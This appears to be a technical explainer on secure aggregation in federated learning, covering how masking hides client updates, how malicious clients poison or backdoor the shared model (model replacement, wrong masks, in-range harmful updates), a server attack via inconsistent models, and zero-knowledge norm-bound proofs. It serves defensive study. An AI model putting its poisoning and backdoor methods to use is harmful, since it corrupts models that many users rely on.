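# Secure aggregation and poisoning defense in federated learning

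## Why hiding updates from the server blocks checks for poisoning

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays where people produced it, such as on phones or in hospitals. Each participating device or institution (a client) trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server the resulting changes to the model's parameters (an update). The server combines the updates into a new model and sends it out for the next round. Phone keyboards that predict the next word are the standard example, since few people would agree to upload everything they type.

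Federated learning carries two risks. Someone who runs the server or breaks into it may be able to infer a client's data from its update, and someone who controls a client can send a false update that damages the shared model, an attack called poisoning. Secure aggregation, a family of cryptographic protocols that give the server only the sum of the updates, addresses the first risk. But it makes the second worse, because most defenses against poisoning start by examining individual updates.

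### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, set out the usual procedure, federated averaging. At the start of round $t$ the server picks a random group of $n$ clients, the cohort, and sends them the current parameters $w_t$. Each client runs several passes of gradient descent over its own data, which means that it repeatedly nudges the parameters in the direction that lowers the model's error. Client $k$ ends up with its own parameters $w^k$, and its update is the difference $u_k = w^k - w_t$, a vector with $d$ entries, one for each parameter. The server then applies the average:

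$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} u_k$$

McMahan and colleagues weight each client by its number of training examples, but we use the plain average to keep the arithmetic below short. According to *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023), cohorts usually have between 100 and 10,000 clients, and the length $d$ of each update vector is easily in the hundreds of thousands or millions. These sizes matter because a check on the updates may have to cover every entry of every vector.

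A single update can reveal a great deal about a client's data. If the model's inputs are just the words in a text, the non-zero entries of the gradient show exactly which words the user typed, as McMahan and colleagues pointed out in a footnote. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) showed in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* that the problem extends to neural networks for images and language. Their attacker starts with dummy data, computes its gradient, and adjusts the data until this gradient matches the one the client shared. The method recovered images pixel by pixel and text token by token.

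Labels leak even more reliably. *iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) extracted them with certainty from the gradients of any differentiable classifier trained in the usual way (cross-entropy loss, one correct class per example). For a single example, the gradient at the model's output equals the predicted probability for every wrong class and the predicted probability minus one for the right class, so the only negative entry marks the label. Real updates often combine many examples, and McMahan and colleagues noted that a sum of many gradients from a dense network is harder to attack, though still not safe.

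### Masks that cancel

The averaging formula uses only the sum of the updates, so the server can train the model without access to any individual update. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) presents a protocol based on this fact. Each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own.

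In this example, three clients, A, B and C, train a model with a single parameter, so each update is one number. Honest updates are whole numbers from 0 to 33, and all arithmetic is modulo 100, meaning that only the remainder after division by 100 is kept. Three honest updates add up to at most 99, so their sum never wraps around. A and B share the mask 62, A and C share 35, and B and C share 81. In each pair, the client that comes first in the alphabet adds the mask.

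| Client | Update | Masks | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +62 +35 | 1 |
| B | 7 | −62 +81 | 26 |
| C | 5 | −35 −81 | 89 |
| Sum, modulo 100 | 16 | 0 | 16 |

The server adds 1, 26 and 89, gets 116, and keeps the last two digits, 16, which is the true sum. Each message on its own is a uniformly random number, and the three together are equally consistent with every combination of updates that adds up to 16. In a real run the masks are vectors of length $d$, and sending them from phone to phone would use too much bandwidth. So each pair of clients exchanges public keys, derives a short shared seed from them, and expands the seed into the full mask with a pseudorandom generator.

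Phones can also lose their connection halfway through. Suppose that C agrees on its masks but drops out before it sends anything. The server holds 1 + 26 = 27, which still contains the masks 35 and 81 that C was supposed to cancel. The repair uses secret sharing, which splits a value into pieces so that any $t$ pieces rebuild it and any $t-1$ pieces reveal nothing. Before the masking step, each client splits its secret key this way and gives the pieces to the other clients. With $t = 2$, A and B can give the server enough pieces to rebuild C's key and, with it, the two leftover masks. Subtracting their sum, 116, from 27 leaves 11 modulo 100, the correct sum for A and B.

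This repair can expose the update of a client that was only slow. If C's 89 arrives a moment later, the server can add back 35 and 81 and recover C's update, 5. Bonawitz and colleagues prevented this by adding a second mask that each client draws privately and, like its key, splits into pieces. The server may collect the pieces of a client's key if that client dropped out, or the pieces of its private mask if its message arrived. Honest clients never hand over both kinds for the same client, so the private mask still hides the update in a late message.

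The overhead of secure aggregation is manageable. With 1,024 clients and updates of about a million 16-bit entries, each client transfers 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection. Dropouts add the most overhead. In the prototype, with 1,000 clients and 100,000 entries, the server's computation took about five seconds when every client stayed and nearly seven minutes when 30 percent left. *Secure Single-Server Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* (Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues, 2020) reduced the overhead by having each client share masks with a small set of neighbors instead of the whole cohort. The number of neighbors grows only with the logarithm of the cohort size. Against semi-honest parties, who follow the protocol but try to learn from what they receive, this version handles a billion clients with the same per-client overhead that the 2017 protocol has for a thousand.

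The security proof for the 2017 protocol covers the privacy of honest clients' inputs but not the correctness of the sum, and nothing in the protocol stops a client from masking any value.

### Poisoning, and the client that outweighs the rest

Attackers may poison a model to lower its overall accuracy, which is called an untargeted attack, or to plant a backdoor. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) observes that the server's operator will eventually notice an untargeted attack because accuracy isn't improving. A backdoor is harder to spot because the model goes wrong only on inputs that the attacker chose. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) made an image classifier label cars with racing stripes as birds, and made a word predictor complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". Both backdoors work without anyone altering the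 photo or the sentence when the model is used.

An attacker who only doctors a client's training data and then follows the normal procedure doesn't get far in one round, since averaging dilutes the result and later rounds wash it out. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had the attacker write the update directly, which is known as model poisoning, and their method is model replacement. The attacker first trains a complete model $X$ that contains the backdoor and does well on everything else. To make the next shared model equal to $X$, the attacker solves the averaging formula for its own update:

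$$u_{\text{attacker}} = n(X - w_t) - \sum_{\text{others}} u_k \approx n(X - w_t)$$

The approximation holds late in training, when the honest updates reflect quirks of each client's data and mostly cancel out. The attacker can therefore undo the division by $n$ by multiplying its change by about $n$, without knowing anything about the other clients.

The factor changes if the server scales the average by a learning rate. In the image experiments, the right factor was 100 even though only ten clients took part per round, because the server divided each round's average by ten. An attacker who doesn't know the factor can raise it each round and observe the effect on the model. A single malicious client, selected for one round, was enough to plant the backdoor.

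Now let the attacker control C in the three-client example and aim to move the parameter by 20. C multiplies 20 by three and uses 60 as its update. Its message is 60 − 35 − 81, or 44 modulo 100. The server receives 1, 26 and 44, computes a sum of 71, and moves the parameter by almost 24 where honest clients would have moved it by about 5. (The attack overshoots 20 because 4 and 7 don't cancel.)

Without masks, the server would have seen 4, 7 and 60. The 60 stands out and is outside the permitted range of 0 to 33. With masks, C's message has changed from 89 to 44, and neither number looks unusual. Exactly 10,000 combinations of three updates add up to 71 modulo 100, and the messages are equally consistent with all of them. One combination is 23, 24 and 24, which could come from three honest clients with large updates.

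The server could treat the jump in the sum from 16 to 71 as a warning, but it couldn't tell from the sum which client to exclude. Bonawitz and colleagues noted that the server can discard an obviously malformed sum and run the round again with different clients, but they conceded that a client could escape notice by, for example, doubling its real values. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that the backdoor still takes hold when the attacker scales by less than the full factor, so the attacker can accept a weaker backdoor in exchange for a smaller jump.

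### What each check needs to read

A server that has only the sum of the updates can compute another quantity only if every set of updates with that sum gives the same value. The quantities that common defenses rely on don't meet this condition, because they differ between the two sets of updates in the example.

| Quantity | Input it requires | For 4, 7, 60 | For 23, 24, 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | The sum | 23.7 | 23.7 |
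| Median | Every client's value for each parameter | 7 | 24 |
| Pairwise distances (for Krum) | Every pair of updates | 3, 53, 56 | 0, 1, 1 |
| Updates above a limit of 33 | The size of each update | One | None |

The median in the table is the coordinate-wise median, which takes the middle value across clients separately for each parameter. One enormous value can't drag it far, but the server has to know how the clients' values are ordered. Krum is a rule that picks one update and throws the others away. To tolerate $f$ malicious clients, it adds up each update's distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbors and adopts the update with the lowest total. (Three clients are too few to run it, so the table lists only the distances.)

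Similarity checks compare the directions of clients' updates, usually by the cosine of the angle between them, to find clients whose updates differ from the majority or are suspiciously alike. In a model with two parameters, the updates (10, 0) and (0, 10) are perpendicular and have cosine 0, while the updates (5, 5) and (5, 5) are parallel and have cosine 1. Both pairs add up to (10, 10), so a server that sees only the sum cannot tell them apart.

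A norm bound, a limit $B$ on the size of an update, can be checked for each client separately, without comparing clients' updates. The size is usually the Euclidean length (L2) or the largest entry (L-infinity). Lycklama and colleagues chose norm bounds because anomaly detection and median-like rules add too much overhead to be practical on hidden updates, while a norm bound adds less.

Bonawitz and colleagues listed unchecked inputs as an open problem in 2017, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues were the first to state the consequence for defenses. In the original version of their paper, they wrote that secure aggregation helps the attacker because the server can neither detect an abnormal update nor identify the client that sent it. A later version calls such detection "provably impossible" unless it is built into the aggregation protocol, and says that doing this securely and efficiently is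 a difficult open problem. Some later designs work around the conflict. *BaFFLe* (2020), for example, assumes that poisoned updates can't be kept out without inspecting them, and looks for backdoors in the combined model instead.

Dropping secure aggregation would not be enough to make the server safe, because defenses that need individual updates can still fail when they have them. Honest clients' updates vary widely because their data does, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues got backdoored models to pass as ordinary by training them with an extra penalty for looking abnormal. Krum helped the attacker, because late in training it favors updates close to the current model. The attacker can submit a backdoored model that is close by, and no averaging dilutes it. The median resists attackers who scale up their updates, but in the same study's word-prediction task it lowered accuracy from 19.3 to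 16.2 percent even without an attack.

### Tools for checking hidden updates

Cryptographers have several ways to satisfy the exception in that impossibility claim. The simplest ingredient is a commitment, a value that a client publishes that hides a number but prevents the client from changing it later. Some commitments are additive, so anyone can combine the commitments to 4, 7 and 60 into a commitment to 71. This ties each client's hidden number to the sum that the server computes.

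A zero-knowledge proof convinces the server that a committed number meets some condition, such as lying between 0 and 33, without revealing anything else about it. In the example, C could not produce a valid proof for 60. Bonawitz and colleagues judged in 2017 that even one such proof would require more resources than their entire protocol. Much of the work since then has aimed to make the proofs more efficient.

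Secret sharing can protect the updates as well as the keys. C could split its 60 into 85 and 75, which add up to 60 modulo 100, and send one share to each of two servers. Neither share alone reveals anything about C's update. Each server adds up the shares it receives, and adding the two totals modulo 100 gives the sum of all the updates. C's update stays private only as long as the servers don't combine their shares of it.

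Secure multiparty computation (MPC) lets several parties compute an agreed function of their private inputs while learning only the output. Secure aggregation is the special case in which the function is a sum. MPC can in principle also compute a median or run Krum, but these require much more computation and communication than a sum.

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Some schemes allow only addition, while others also allow multiplication. Only the holder of the decryption key can read the result, so it matters who that is.

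A trusted execution environment (TEE) uses hardware instead of these protocols. It is an isolated area of a processor where code runs hidden from the machine's operator. Before sending anything, each client can verify which code is running through remote attestation, a statement signed by the hardware. The code can apply any rule to the plain updates, but clients have to trust the chip and its maker.

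Differential privacy concerns what the output reveals, however the parties compute it. A randomized procedure $M$ satisfies it with parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's data and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

In differential privacy, a small $\varepsilon$ means that no single person changes the distribution of results by much. Federated learning usually achieves this by multiplying each update $u$ by $\min(1, B/\lVert u \rVert)$, which clips its length to at most $B$, and then adding random noise to the sum or average. Clipping also limits a poisoner, but only if someone enforces it. When masks hide individual updates from the server, a malicious client can skip the clipping.

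### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have combined these tools in many ways, and they support their claims with different kinds of evidence that can't replace one another. A security proof establishes, under stated assumptions, what a malicious client can do to the sum and what the server can learn. Even if the proof guarantees that every update has length at most $B$, it doesn't show how much an update of length $B$ can harm a model. Poisoning experiments measure that harm, but only for the attacks, datasets and models tested. Statistical theorems cover every attack within a defined class, but they require assumptions about the data or the learning problem that deep networks may not satisfy.

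Protocol benchmarks measure how much time and bandwidth a check uses for a given $n$ and $d$, which determines whether a phone could run it. Cryptanalysis tries to break a scheme or extract more from its messages than its designers intended, which tests whether the check leaks the data that secure aggregation was meant to protect. Deployed systems provide evidence of which protections operators have been willing to run on real devices, and at what scale.

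## What security proofs guarantee about a malicious client's influence

Security proofs for secure aggregation compare the real protocol with an imaginary one in which each client privately sends its update to a trusted party. This party, called the ideal functionality, adds up the updates and tells the server only the sum. The real protocol counts as private if the server learns no more from it than it would from the trusted party.

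### How a proof compares the two

The proof constructs a simulator, an algorithm that receives only what the trusted party would disclose and must fake the messages of a real run. In the earlier example, clients A, B and C have updates 4, 7 and 5, so the simulator receives their sum, 16. It draws two random numbers, such as 50 and 13, as the messages from A and B, and picks 53 as the message from C so that the total is 116, or 16 modulo 100. The real messages, 1, 26 and 89, are also random numbers with that total, so nobody can tell which set is fake. The real messages therefore can't contain any information about the updates beyond their sum.

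Bonawitz and colleagues proved this for their full protocol by starting from a real run and replacing one ingredient at a time. They replaced the encrypted key pieces with encryptions of zero, and the masks generated from short seeds with truly random ones. After the last replacement, the messages no longer depend on any individual update. Anyone who could detect one of the replacements could also break the encryption, the key agreement or the pseudorandom generator.

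If some clients collude with the server, the simulator also receives their inputs. A server that colludes with B and C can subtract their updates, 7 and 5, from the sum, 16, to get A's update, and no protocol that outputs the sum can prevent this. The theorem therefore also guarantees that each sum covers a minimum number of clients. With the right threshold for rebuilding keys, a malicious server that colludes with just under a third of the cohort still gets only sums that cover at least a third of the clients.

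### A private sum can be wrong

These theorems limit what the server can learn, but none guarantees a correct sum. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious client can distort the result by submitting a value outside the permitted range, giving other clients inconsistent pieces of its keys, or returning false pieces when the server removes the masks. It can also prevent the server from getting any sum by sending malformed messages that make too many clients quit.

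C can also change the sum by using the wrong mask. Suppose C keeps its honest update of 5 but subtracts 26 instead of 81, the mask it shares with B. Its message is 5 − 35 − 26, or 44 modulo 100. C sends the same message when it submits 60 with the correct masks, so the sum is again 71. By choosing the error, C can produce any total from 0 to 99.

Checking the update alone would therefore not limit C's influence. C could commit to 5, truthfully prove that 5 lies between 0 and 33, and then mask it incorrectly. The ACORN protocols by Bell and colleagues address this by requiring clients to prove facts about their masks as well as their updates.

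### Disruption resistance

Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo (2025), in *Armadillo*, a secure aggregation system with checks on clients' inputs, define what a correct result means when some clients are malicious. Let $f$ be the sum and $\mathcal{Z}$ the set of all possible inputs. A protocol is robust if a server that follows it, facing $m$ malicious clients, always obtains a value from the set

$$\{\, f(I_{\text{honest}}, I_{\text{adv}}) \;:\; I_{\text{adv}} \in \mathcal{Z}^m \,\}$$

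Here $I_{\text{honest}}$ stands for the inputs of the honest clients that stay connected, and $I_{\text{adv}}$ for any $m$ inputs from $\mathcal{Z}$. Whatever the malicious clients do with masks or keys, and whichever messages they withhold, they could have achieved the same result by following the protocol with some choice of inputs. Disruption resistance is the same condition with $\mathcal{Z}$ restricted to inputs the operator considers valid, such as vectors of length at most $B$.

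The robustness guarantee depends heavily on how inputs are restricted. In the example, A and B together contribute 11. If C may submit anything from 0 to 99, every total modulo 100 is possible, so robustness guarantees only that the server gets some total. If C's input must lie between 0 and 33, the total must lie between 11 and 44, so it cannot be 71.

Armadillo's theorem assumes that the attacker chooses which clients to corrupt before the round starts, and that the malicious and disconnected clients stay below set fractions of the cohort (the main benchmarks assume at most 5 percent of each). It also relies on standard assumptions that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve.

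A related definition comes from Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *EIFFeL*, who call it secure aggregation with verified inputs. The server publishes a test, $\text{Valid}(u)$, and the output must satisfy

$$\text{out} = \sum_{i \in C_{\text{valid}}} u_i, \qquad C_{\text{honest}} \subseteq C_{\text{valid}}, \qquad \text{Valid}(u_i) = 1 \text{ for every } i \in C_{\text{valid}}$$

except with negligible probability. The sum thus includes every honest client, plus any malicious clients whose updates pass the test. The test can be a norm bound, but EIFFeL supports any check that one can write as additions and multiplications with public parameters.

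The definition also requires privacy, even against a server that violates the protocol. But Roy Chowdhury and colleagues assume an honest server for the correctness of the sum, because an operator who wants a good model has no reason to accept invalid updates. They also assume that honest clients' updates pass the test. Clients can check this before sending, but under a tight norm bound some will have to clip their updates or skip the round.

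### Aborting or excluding the cheater

When a protocol detects cheating, it can stop, or it can remove the cheater's update and finish the sum. Stopping keeps a bad update out of the model, but it lets a single client block training, as Roy Chowdhury and colleagues point out. If 1 percent of a large population is malicious and the server draws cohorts of 100 at random, the chance that a cohort has no malicious client is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 percent. If every malicious client cheats when selected, the other 63 percent or so of rounds end without a sum.

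In ACORN-detect, the simpler of the two ACORN protocols, clients prove the correctness of their masks collectively, so a failed proof shows that someone cheated but not who. The server can try again with another cohort, but the cheater remains in the population.

Exclusion is harder because the server has to know which client cheated, and malicious clients can make false accusations. In Armadillo, a small committee of clients holds pieces of the keys. A member that receives a bad piece from a client complains to the server and attaches a proof of what it received, so it can't frame an honest client. In ACORN-robust, the second ACORN protocol, each pair of clients instead commits to the mask they share, and the server looks for mismatches. This protocol guarantees a result as long as the numbers of cheaters and dropouts stay below set limits.

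Ma and colleagues' comparison table lists EIFFeL as robust, but their discussion of related work places it among the protocols that abort. The table is right, since EIFFeL's definition requires the protocol to remove invalid updates and keep all the honest ones.

### How far a bounded update can move the model

Suppose that a protocol enforces a norm bound, so that every update satisfies $\lVert u_i \rVert \le B$, and that a set $M$ of $k$ clients is malicious. If those clients had all sent zero, the average would lack their terms. The difference they make is

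$$\left\lVert \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in M} u_i \right\rVert \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in M} \lVert u_i \rVert \;\le\; \frac{kB}{n}$$

The malicious clients reach the limit of $kB/n$ by all sending the same vector of length $B$. If we instead compare their updates with other permitted ones, such as those they would have sent if they were honest, the limit doubles to $2kB/n$, because two vectors of length $B$ that point in opposite directions are $2B$ apart.

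The limit of $2kB/n$ also holds if the server excludes the $k$ malicious clients and averages over the remaining $n-k$. Excluding them changes the average by $k/n$ times the distance between the malicious clients' mean and the honest clients' mean, and that distance is at most $2B$.

For one malicious client in a cohort of 100, the limits are as follows.

| Comparison | One round | 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
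| The malicious client sends zero | 0.01B | 5B |
| The malicious client sends another permitted update | 0.02B | 10B |

The bound strongly restricts what a malicious client can do in a single round. The client can replace the current model with a backdoored one only if the two models are within about $0.01B$ of each other.

But the limit applies to each round separately, and the proof doesn't rule out an attacker pushing in the same direction every round. An attacker who controls 1 percent of the population has, on average, one client in each cohort of 100. Over 500 rounds, its pushes can add up to $5B$, five times the length of the longest permitted update.

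This total counts only what the attacker contributes directly. Honest clients train from the altered model, so their updates change as well. In a simple model of this, honest updates undo a fraction $\lambda$ of the attacker's displacement $e_t$ in each round:

$$e_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\,e_t + 0.01B$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the displacement never exceeds $0.1B$. After 500 rounds, it reaches $0.99B$ with $\lambda = 0.01$ and the full $5B$ with $\lambda = 0$. The attacker therefore does best in directions that honest clients don't correct, which is why backdoors on inputs that are rare in honest clients' data are a particular concern. Honest training could also amplify the displacement, so the attacked model can end up more than $5B$ from the model that honest training would have produced.

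Dropouts weaken the bound because the server averages over fewer clients. If 30 of the 100 clients disconnect and the malicious one stays, its maximum influence in one round rises from $B/100$ to $B/70$.

The choice of norm also affects how much a malicious client can change. In Armadillo's benchmarks, updates have up to about 16,000 entries. The L-infinity bound limits each entry to a whole number between −6 and 6, and the L2 bound limits the update's Euclidean length to 512. An update of that size with a 6 in every entry would have a length of about 768, so the L2 bound restricts an attacker who spreads the change over all the parameters. If the attacker concentrates on one parameter, the L-infinity bound limits the change to 6, whereas the L2 bound alone would allow 512.

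### Harmful updates within the bound

Disruption resistance lets a client submit any permitted input. In the example, C's honest update is 5, but it can submit 33 and raise the total from 16 to 44. A proof that 33 is in range is valid whether C computed the number from its data or made it up. The trusted party in the ideal functionality would also accept 33, so a protocol can match the ideal functionality perfectly and still produce a poisoned model.

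A more elaborate test wouldn't remove this difficulty. Any test of the form $\text{Valid}(u)$ gives the same answer for the same vector, regardless of who sends it or why. If an honest client with unusual data could produce a certain update, a test that accepts it from this client also accepts it from an attacker who sends the same update. Stricter tests leave attackers fewer options but also reject more honest clients.

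Even a proof that a client ran the training procedure correctly wouldn't prevent poisoning, because the client can mislabel its photos and train on them exactly as instructed. To rule this out, someone would have to verify the data itself, which federated learning doesn't let anyone else see. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that sophisticated attacks can evade norm bounds, but argue that the bounds are a practical first line of defense.

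### A server that sends different models

The ideal functionality takes the clients' inputs as given. But in federated learning, each client computes its update from parameters the server sent, so a malicious server can influence the inputs. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, used this to build an attack that works even if a trusted party computes the sum.

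The server sends the correct model to one target client and sends everyone else a model crafted to produce a zero gradient whatever data the client has. One way to do this uses the ReLU, a common neural-network component that outputs zero for every negative input. If the crafted parameters keep its input negative, small changes to the earlier layers don't affect the output, so those layers get a gradient of zero. The attack works equally well with a thousand clients, because only the target contributes anything to the sum. If A is the target in the example, B and C contribute 0, and the sum is just A's update, 4.

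Pasquini and colleagues also built a version that is harder to notice. It manipulates only a few parameters, perhaps two out of millions, so that the target's gradient for those parameters is non-zero only if its data has a property the server is looking for. The other clients' gradients are zero for those parameters and ordinary for the rest. The server can then tell from the sum whether, for example, a particular record was in the target's data.

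Norm checks don't prevent this attack, since an update of zero satisfies any bound. The usual defense is to check that all clients received the same model, which the survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) also recommends. Bell and colleagues prove their protocols secure assuming the attack doesn't happen, and suggest that clients exchange hashes (short fingerprints) of the model and continue only if these match. Ma and colleagues propose that clients send their hashes to the committee, which takes a majority vote and excludes the minority. In the attack above, the target is in the minority, so its update would be left out of the sum. Armadillo's theorem doesn't cover this attack because it assumes the server follows the protocol.

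Matching hashes prove only that the models are identical. A server can still send everyone the same malicious model, designed to make the sum more revealing.

### Whether the privacy proofs survive input checks

Ma and colleagues raised a separate objection to earlier protocols that check inputs, concerning proofs that treat a hash function as a random oracle. A random oracle is an imaginary device that answers each new query with a fresh random value and gives the same answer if the query is repeated. In such a proof, the simulator controls the oracle and can choose some answers late, which cryptographers call programming the oracle.

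Bonawitz and colleagues need this ability when the server is malicious. Such a server chooses which clients to treat as dropouts after it has received the masked updates. The simulator learns which sum it must reproduce only after that choice, when it has already made up a message for every honest client. Ignoring the pairwise masks, suppose the simulator sent 50 for A. A's private mask is $H(b)$, the hash of a secret seed $b$. If A's contribution now has to be 4, the simulator sets $H(b)$ to 46 so that the two add up to 50.

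Ma and colleagues argue that this move fails once clients have to prove that they computed their masks correctly. For this proof, the client must send a commitment to the value of $H(b)$ with its message. When the simulator later changes the value to 46, the commitment still contains the old one. They apply the objection to ACORN-detect and to RoFL, an earlier system that enforces norm bounds, and write that neither comes with a formal proof of its claimed privacy against a malicious server. Bell and colleagues, however, outline a proof for ACORN-detect and refer to the full version of their paper for the details.

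The objection identifies a gap in a method of proof and doesn't give the server a way to attack. Ma and colleagues say that it doesn't rule out protocols that are secure against malicious servers. The objection also fails if the simulator can open a commitment to a different value. ACORN uses Pedersen commitments, which anyone can open this way if they know a secret relation between the commitments' public numbers. A proof for ACORN-detect might therefore succeed if the simulator is allowed to choose those numbers.

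| Protocol | When a client cheats | Server in the privacy claim |
|---|---|---|
| RoFL | Aborts | Malicious (disputed) |
| ACORN-detect | Aborts | Malicious (disputed) |
| ACORN-robust | Excludes the client | Semi-honest |
| Armadillo | Excludes the client | Semi-honest |
| EIFFeL | Excludes the client | Malicious |

Armadillo requires a semi-honest server partly because of how it excludes cheaters. A malicious server could forward an honest client's encrypted key piece to a committee member with the wrong commitment. The member would then complain, and the complaint would reveal the key to that ciphertext. In EIFFeL, each client splits its whole update into pieces and distributes them among the other clients instead of hiding the update under a mask. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that sharing the whole update could avoid having to program the oracle, but they reject this for Armadillo because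 it needs too much communication.

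## Zero-knowledge proofs of bounded updates with a single server

A norm bound is useful only if it is practical for clients to prove that they respect it. According to Bell and colleagues, a range-checking protocol that Karakoç, Önen and Bilgin published in 2021 needed so much computation that it was tested only on vectors with 16 entries. In 2023, ACORN-detect checked 250,000 entries in under 80 seconds on a laptop.

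The proofs in ACORN and Armadillo follow the same steps. The client commits to its update, then proves that every entry lies in a small range, that the squares of the entries add up to at most $B^2$, and that the masked vector that enters the sum was made from the committed update. The example below uses an update with two entries, (3, 1), and the bound $B = 4$. All arithmetic is modulo 101, because the proofs need a prime modulus.

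### The commitment

The client needs a commitment that stays short however long the update is. A Pedersen vector commitment uses public elements $g_1, \dots, g_d$ and $h$ of a mathematical group, chosen so that nobody knows how to write one as a product of powers of the others. The client draws a random number $r$ and publishes

$$C = h^r\, g_1^{u_1} g_2^{u_2} \cdots g_d^{u_d}$$

In ACORN, the commitment $C$ is 256 bits long, regardless of how many entries the update $u$ has. The random factor $h^r$ makes every value of $C$ equally likely, so $C$ reveals nothing about $u$. To open $C$ as a different vector, the client would have to find a relation between the group elements, which is as hard as computing discrete logarithms.

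Multiplying two commitments adds the vectors inside them, and the last step of the proof relies on this. But arithmetic on the exponents is modulo a prime $q$, which is 101 in the example and has 76 digits in Armadillo. A proof about the committed numbers therefore holds only modulo $q$.

### Why every entry needs a range

Suppose a malicious client commits to (10, 1). This vector has length $\sqrt{101}$, or about 10.05, which is more than twice the limit. Modulo 101, however,

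$$10^2 + 1^2 = 101 \equiv 0$$

If the client had to prove only that its update's squared length modulo 101 is at most 16, the update (10, 1) would pass, because its squared length is 101, which is 0 modulo 101. For any modulus $q$, an attacker can find an update whose squared length is exactly $q$ using at most four nonzero entries, because every positive whole number is the sum of four squares.

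Entries between −4 and 4 don't have this problem, since two of their squares add up to at most 32. To prove that an entry $x$ lies between $-B$ and $B$, the client can show that $B^2 - x^2$ isn't negative, for example by writing it as a sum of four squares. ACORN and Armadillo use a variant that needs only three helper numbers:

$$4x^2 + a^2 + b^2 + c^2 = 4B^2 + 1$$

Suitable helpers exist exactly when $x$ is in the range. For the entry 3, the client can use 5, 2 and 0, since 36 + 25 + 4 + 0 = 65. For the entry 1, it can use 6, 4 and 3. For the entry 10, no whole numbers work, because the first term alone is 400, which is more than 65.

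But 10 does satisfy the equation modulo 101. With the helpers 8, 2 and 1, the left side is 469, which is 65 plus four times 101. The range proof therefore needs another range proof, and Bell and colleagues acknowledge that the argument seems circular.

Armadillo uses a coarse check by Gentry, Halevi and Lyubashevsky (2022) to test whether a client's numbers are bounded. The check draws 128 random rows of coefficients, each of which is 0 with probability 1/2, +1 with probability 1/4 and −1 with probability 1/4. For every row, the client multiplies its numbers by the coefficients, sums the results, adds a random mask and reveals the total. The server accepts if all 128 totals lie within a fixed range.

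If one number is larger than the width of the window, the totals with and without it are too far apart for both to fit. Each row therefore catches the client with probability at least one half, and all 128 rows miss it with probability at most $2^{-128}$. An honest client's total also sometimes lands outside the window. The client then draws a new mask before sending anything, and Ma and colleagues calculate that this takes 2.7 attempts on average.

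The check is coarse because the masks must be much larger than the numbers they hide. With 65,536 numbers, it may accept one that is about 900,000 times the honest maximum. This is too loose for a norm bound but enough to prevent wrap-around, since the squares reach a 76-digit modulus only if the numbers have more than 30 digits. Without wrap-around, the equation with three helpers must hold for ordinary whole numbers, and it sets the exact range.

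A million entries produce a million such equations, and the client proves them all at once. After committing to its numbers, it receives a random value $\rho$ and proves only the sum of the first equation, $\rho$ times the second, $\rho^2$ times the third, and so on. If any equation is false, the errors are the coefficients of a polynomial in $\rho$, and the combined equation holds only if $\rho$ is one of its roots. A million equations give fewer than a million roots, out of about $10^{76}$ possible values. In practice, the client computes $\rho$ by hashing its own commitments, which saves a message and prevents it from simply choosing a $\rho$ that would hide an error.

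### The sum of squares

The client can prove the length in a similar way, by filling the gap between its squared length and $B^2$ with four helper numbers:

$$u_1^2 + \cdots + u_d^2 + a_1^2 + a_2^2 + a_3^2 + a_4^2 = B^2$$

For the update (3, 1), the squared length is 10 and the gap is 6, so the helpers can be 2, 1, 1 and 0. The malicious update (10, 1) satisfies the equation modulo 101 with the helpers 4, 0, 0 and 0, because 100 + 1 + 16 is 117, or 16 modulo 101. The range rules this out because the squares of six numbers between −4 and 4 add up to at most 96, which is less than 117. If the operator wants to limit only the Euclidean length, the coarse check is enough for this step.

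The client still has to prove the equation without revealing the numbers. ACORN and Armadillo do this with Bulletproofs, a proof system by Bünz, Bootle and colleagues (2018), which shows that two committed vectors $x$ and $y$ have a given inner product $c$. (For the length, both are the vector of entries and helpers.) The client splits each vector into a left and a right half and merges the halves using a random challenge $z$:

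$$x' = x_L + z\,x_R, \qquad y' = y_L + z^{-1} y_R$$

$$\langle x', y' \rangle = c + z\,\langle x_R, y_L \rangle + z^{-1} \langle x_L, y_R \rangle$$

The client commits to the two cross terms before it learns $z$, so it can't adjust them in response. It then repeats the procedure with the shorter vectors until each has only one number left. Every halving adds two group elements to the proof, so for a million entries the proof has 44 elements, or about 1.4 kilobytes. These proofs use little bandwidth, but they take a lot of computing time because the client still has to process every entry.

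### Tying the proof to the masked vector

The proof so far covers the committed vector, but the server adds up masked vectors. Suppose the client's update is (3, 1) and its masks add up to (70, 45), so its honest message is (73, 46). The client also commits to its total mask and proves that the committed update and the committed mask add up to the message. If it commits to (3, 1) but sends (80, 46), which is (10, 1) plus the mask, the proof fails.

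The client can get around this by committing to (77, 45) as its mask. Each client would have to prove that it derived its masks from the right keys and seeds to prevent this directly, but running key agreement and a pseudorandom generator inside a zero-knowledge proof takes a lot of computation. ACORN-detect checks only the total. At the end of the round, the server has the sum $s$ of all the clients' masks. It multiplies the mask commitments $C_i$ together and divides the product by $g^s$ (short for $g_1^{s_1} g_2^{s_2} \cdots$). If the masks are correct, the powers of $g$ cancel, leaving $h$ raised to the sum of the clients' random numbers $r_i$.

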